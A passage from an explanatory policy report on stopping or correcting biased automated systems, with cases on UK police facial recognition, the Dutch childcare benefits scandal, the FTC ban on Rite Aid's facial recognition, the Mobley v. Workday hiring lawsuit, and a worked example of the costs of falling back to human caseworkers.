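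The replacement algorithm, from Idemia, performed far better in the laboratory. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every volunteer in the database and made no false matches for any group. Police will still need to test it on the poor-quality images they use. The Home Office had planned an operational trial for early 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said in November that forces could introduce the algorithm "from next year". At 25,000 searches a month, police will have run more than 600,000 searches on the old algorithm since they reversed the threshold.

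A software upgrade may have been a smaller change that was available sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, though that is the vendor's own assessment. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which announces an investigation by MPs into police technology, reports that the government had abandoned attempts to modernise the database because of issues with time, cost and quality, so upgrading may not have been simple.

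The government now plans to give an outside body the power that was missing in 2024. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent regulator that would monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the regulator could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plan but asks whether the regulator will have enough resources and what its oversight will involve. Parliament has not yet passed the law. Forces could test routinely for bias without it, and the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all of them to do so.

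### A late stop in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, years passed between the warnings and the response. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to choose which benefit applications its staff would check. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents who had made small mistakes, or none, had to repay entire years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Many lost their savings or their homes.

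In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families. The tax authority stopped using nationality to assess risk in October 2018, according to the data protection authority, which later ruled the practice discriminatory. But the harsh repayments continued until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court changed its reading of the law. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

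Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion. The model did not cause all of this harm, since staff also singled out families without it and the repayment rules made the consequences of a check disastrous. Switching the model off in 2017 would have protected some families from selection, but protecting the rest would have required changing the rules.

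### A ban imposed on Rite Aid

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that these were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC gave no total for the people affected.

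According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not track false matches afterwards. Over five days, one person's image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops. Even a crude automatic trigger would have caught that, since nobody could have visited so many shops that quickly.

In December 2023 the FTC announced an order that banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid later used a similar system, it would have to monitor the risks and stop if it could not control them. The company accepted the order but disputed the allegations. It had already switched off the original system in July 2020, while Reuters was investigating it, and said it had done so before the FTC's inquiry began. The order came 41 months later and prevented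 the company from bringing the system back. It provided no compensation for the customers whom staff had wrongly stopped.

The FTC relied on a law against unfair business practices, so it did not have to prove that Rite Aid intended to discriminate, or even that the harm fell on a protected group. Consumer protection law may therefore offer a way to stop or change a running system where discrimination law is weak, but only if a regulator chooses to act.

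### Lawsuits as a way to change a system

People who believe a system has harmed them can also sue. The best-known case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday may act as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, one case could change a tool that many employers share, which would make such lawsuits a suitable remedy for algorithmic monoculture. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

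On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law does not cover people outside the state who apply for jobs outside it, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but the claims about race, sex and age remain.

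No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. It says its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. That would answer a charge of disparate treatment, but a qualification can also be a proxy for a protected trait. Court filings say employers used Workday's software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. This figure shows the possible scale of the case, but not how many rejections the disputed features caused. More than three years after Mobley sued, the case has not required Workday to change anything.

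### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, in which it argued that the law could cover Workday. The federal position changed on 23 April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September the EEOC moved to close workers' pending disparate-impact complaints, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and the EEOC's vote to rescind its guidelines followed in 2026.

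Supporters of the retreat argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to take race into account. An employer that fears a lawsuit over a gap in selection rates may adjust its results until the gap disappears, which means treating individuals differently because of their race. The executive order says this conflicts with equal treatment under the Constitution. Supporters also object that employers can be harmed by the threat of litigation even when a gap has an innocent cause.

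Opponents reply that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so agencies are declining to enforce a law still in force. They also point out that employers can already defend a practice that the job requires. Their argument is especially strong for software, which can learn bias without anyone intending it. The supporters' concern about adjusted results is also weaker when a developer chooses a fairer model before anyone applies.

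Private lawsuits and cases under state law remain possible. But an applicant usually sees only a rejection, whereas the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court. Without federal investigations, disparities will probably take longer to find. If a system makes a million decisions a month, even a small excess error rate affects many people while a case proceeds.

### What stopping can cost

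The formula at the start of this section subtracts the fallback's errors because stopping the system can make matters worse. Suppose a system makes 500 decisions a day about each of two groups, and caseworkers would take over if the agency stopped it.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system | 3% | 8% | 5 points |
| Wrong decisions by caseworkers | 7% | 5% | 2 points |
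| Effect of stopping, per day | 20 more errors | 15 fewer errors | |

Stopping the system would narrow the gap between the groups, but it would increase total errors by five a day: 15 fewer in group B and 20 more in group A. An agency that looked only at the gap would miss this increase. Amsterdam faced a similar choice when it ended its pilot and returned to caseworkers, who had biases of their own.

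A fallback may also be slow or expensive. If an agency stops software that processes benefit claims, people may wait longer for money they need. If police stop using facial recognition, they may fail to identify violent offenders, and the witnesses they rely on instead also make mistakes. An organisation that stops a system because of a false alarm causes these problems without any benefit.

The drawbacks of stopping or changing a running system are a better reason to prepare a fallback and choose the smallest change that removes the harm than to let a known bias continue. An agency that suspects its fraud model can suspend the penalties first while still paying benefits, because it can often recover an overpayment later but cannot easily give a family back its home. It can also keep the model running in the background, without affecting anyone, and compare its answers with those of the caseworkers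 who have taken over.
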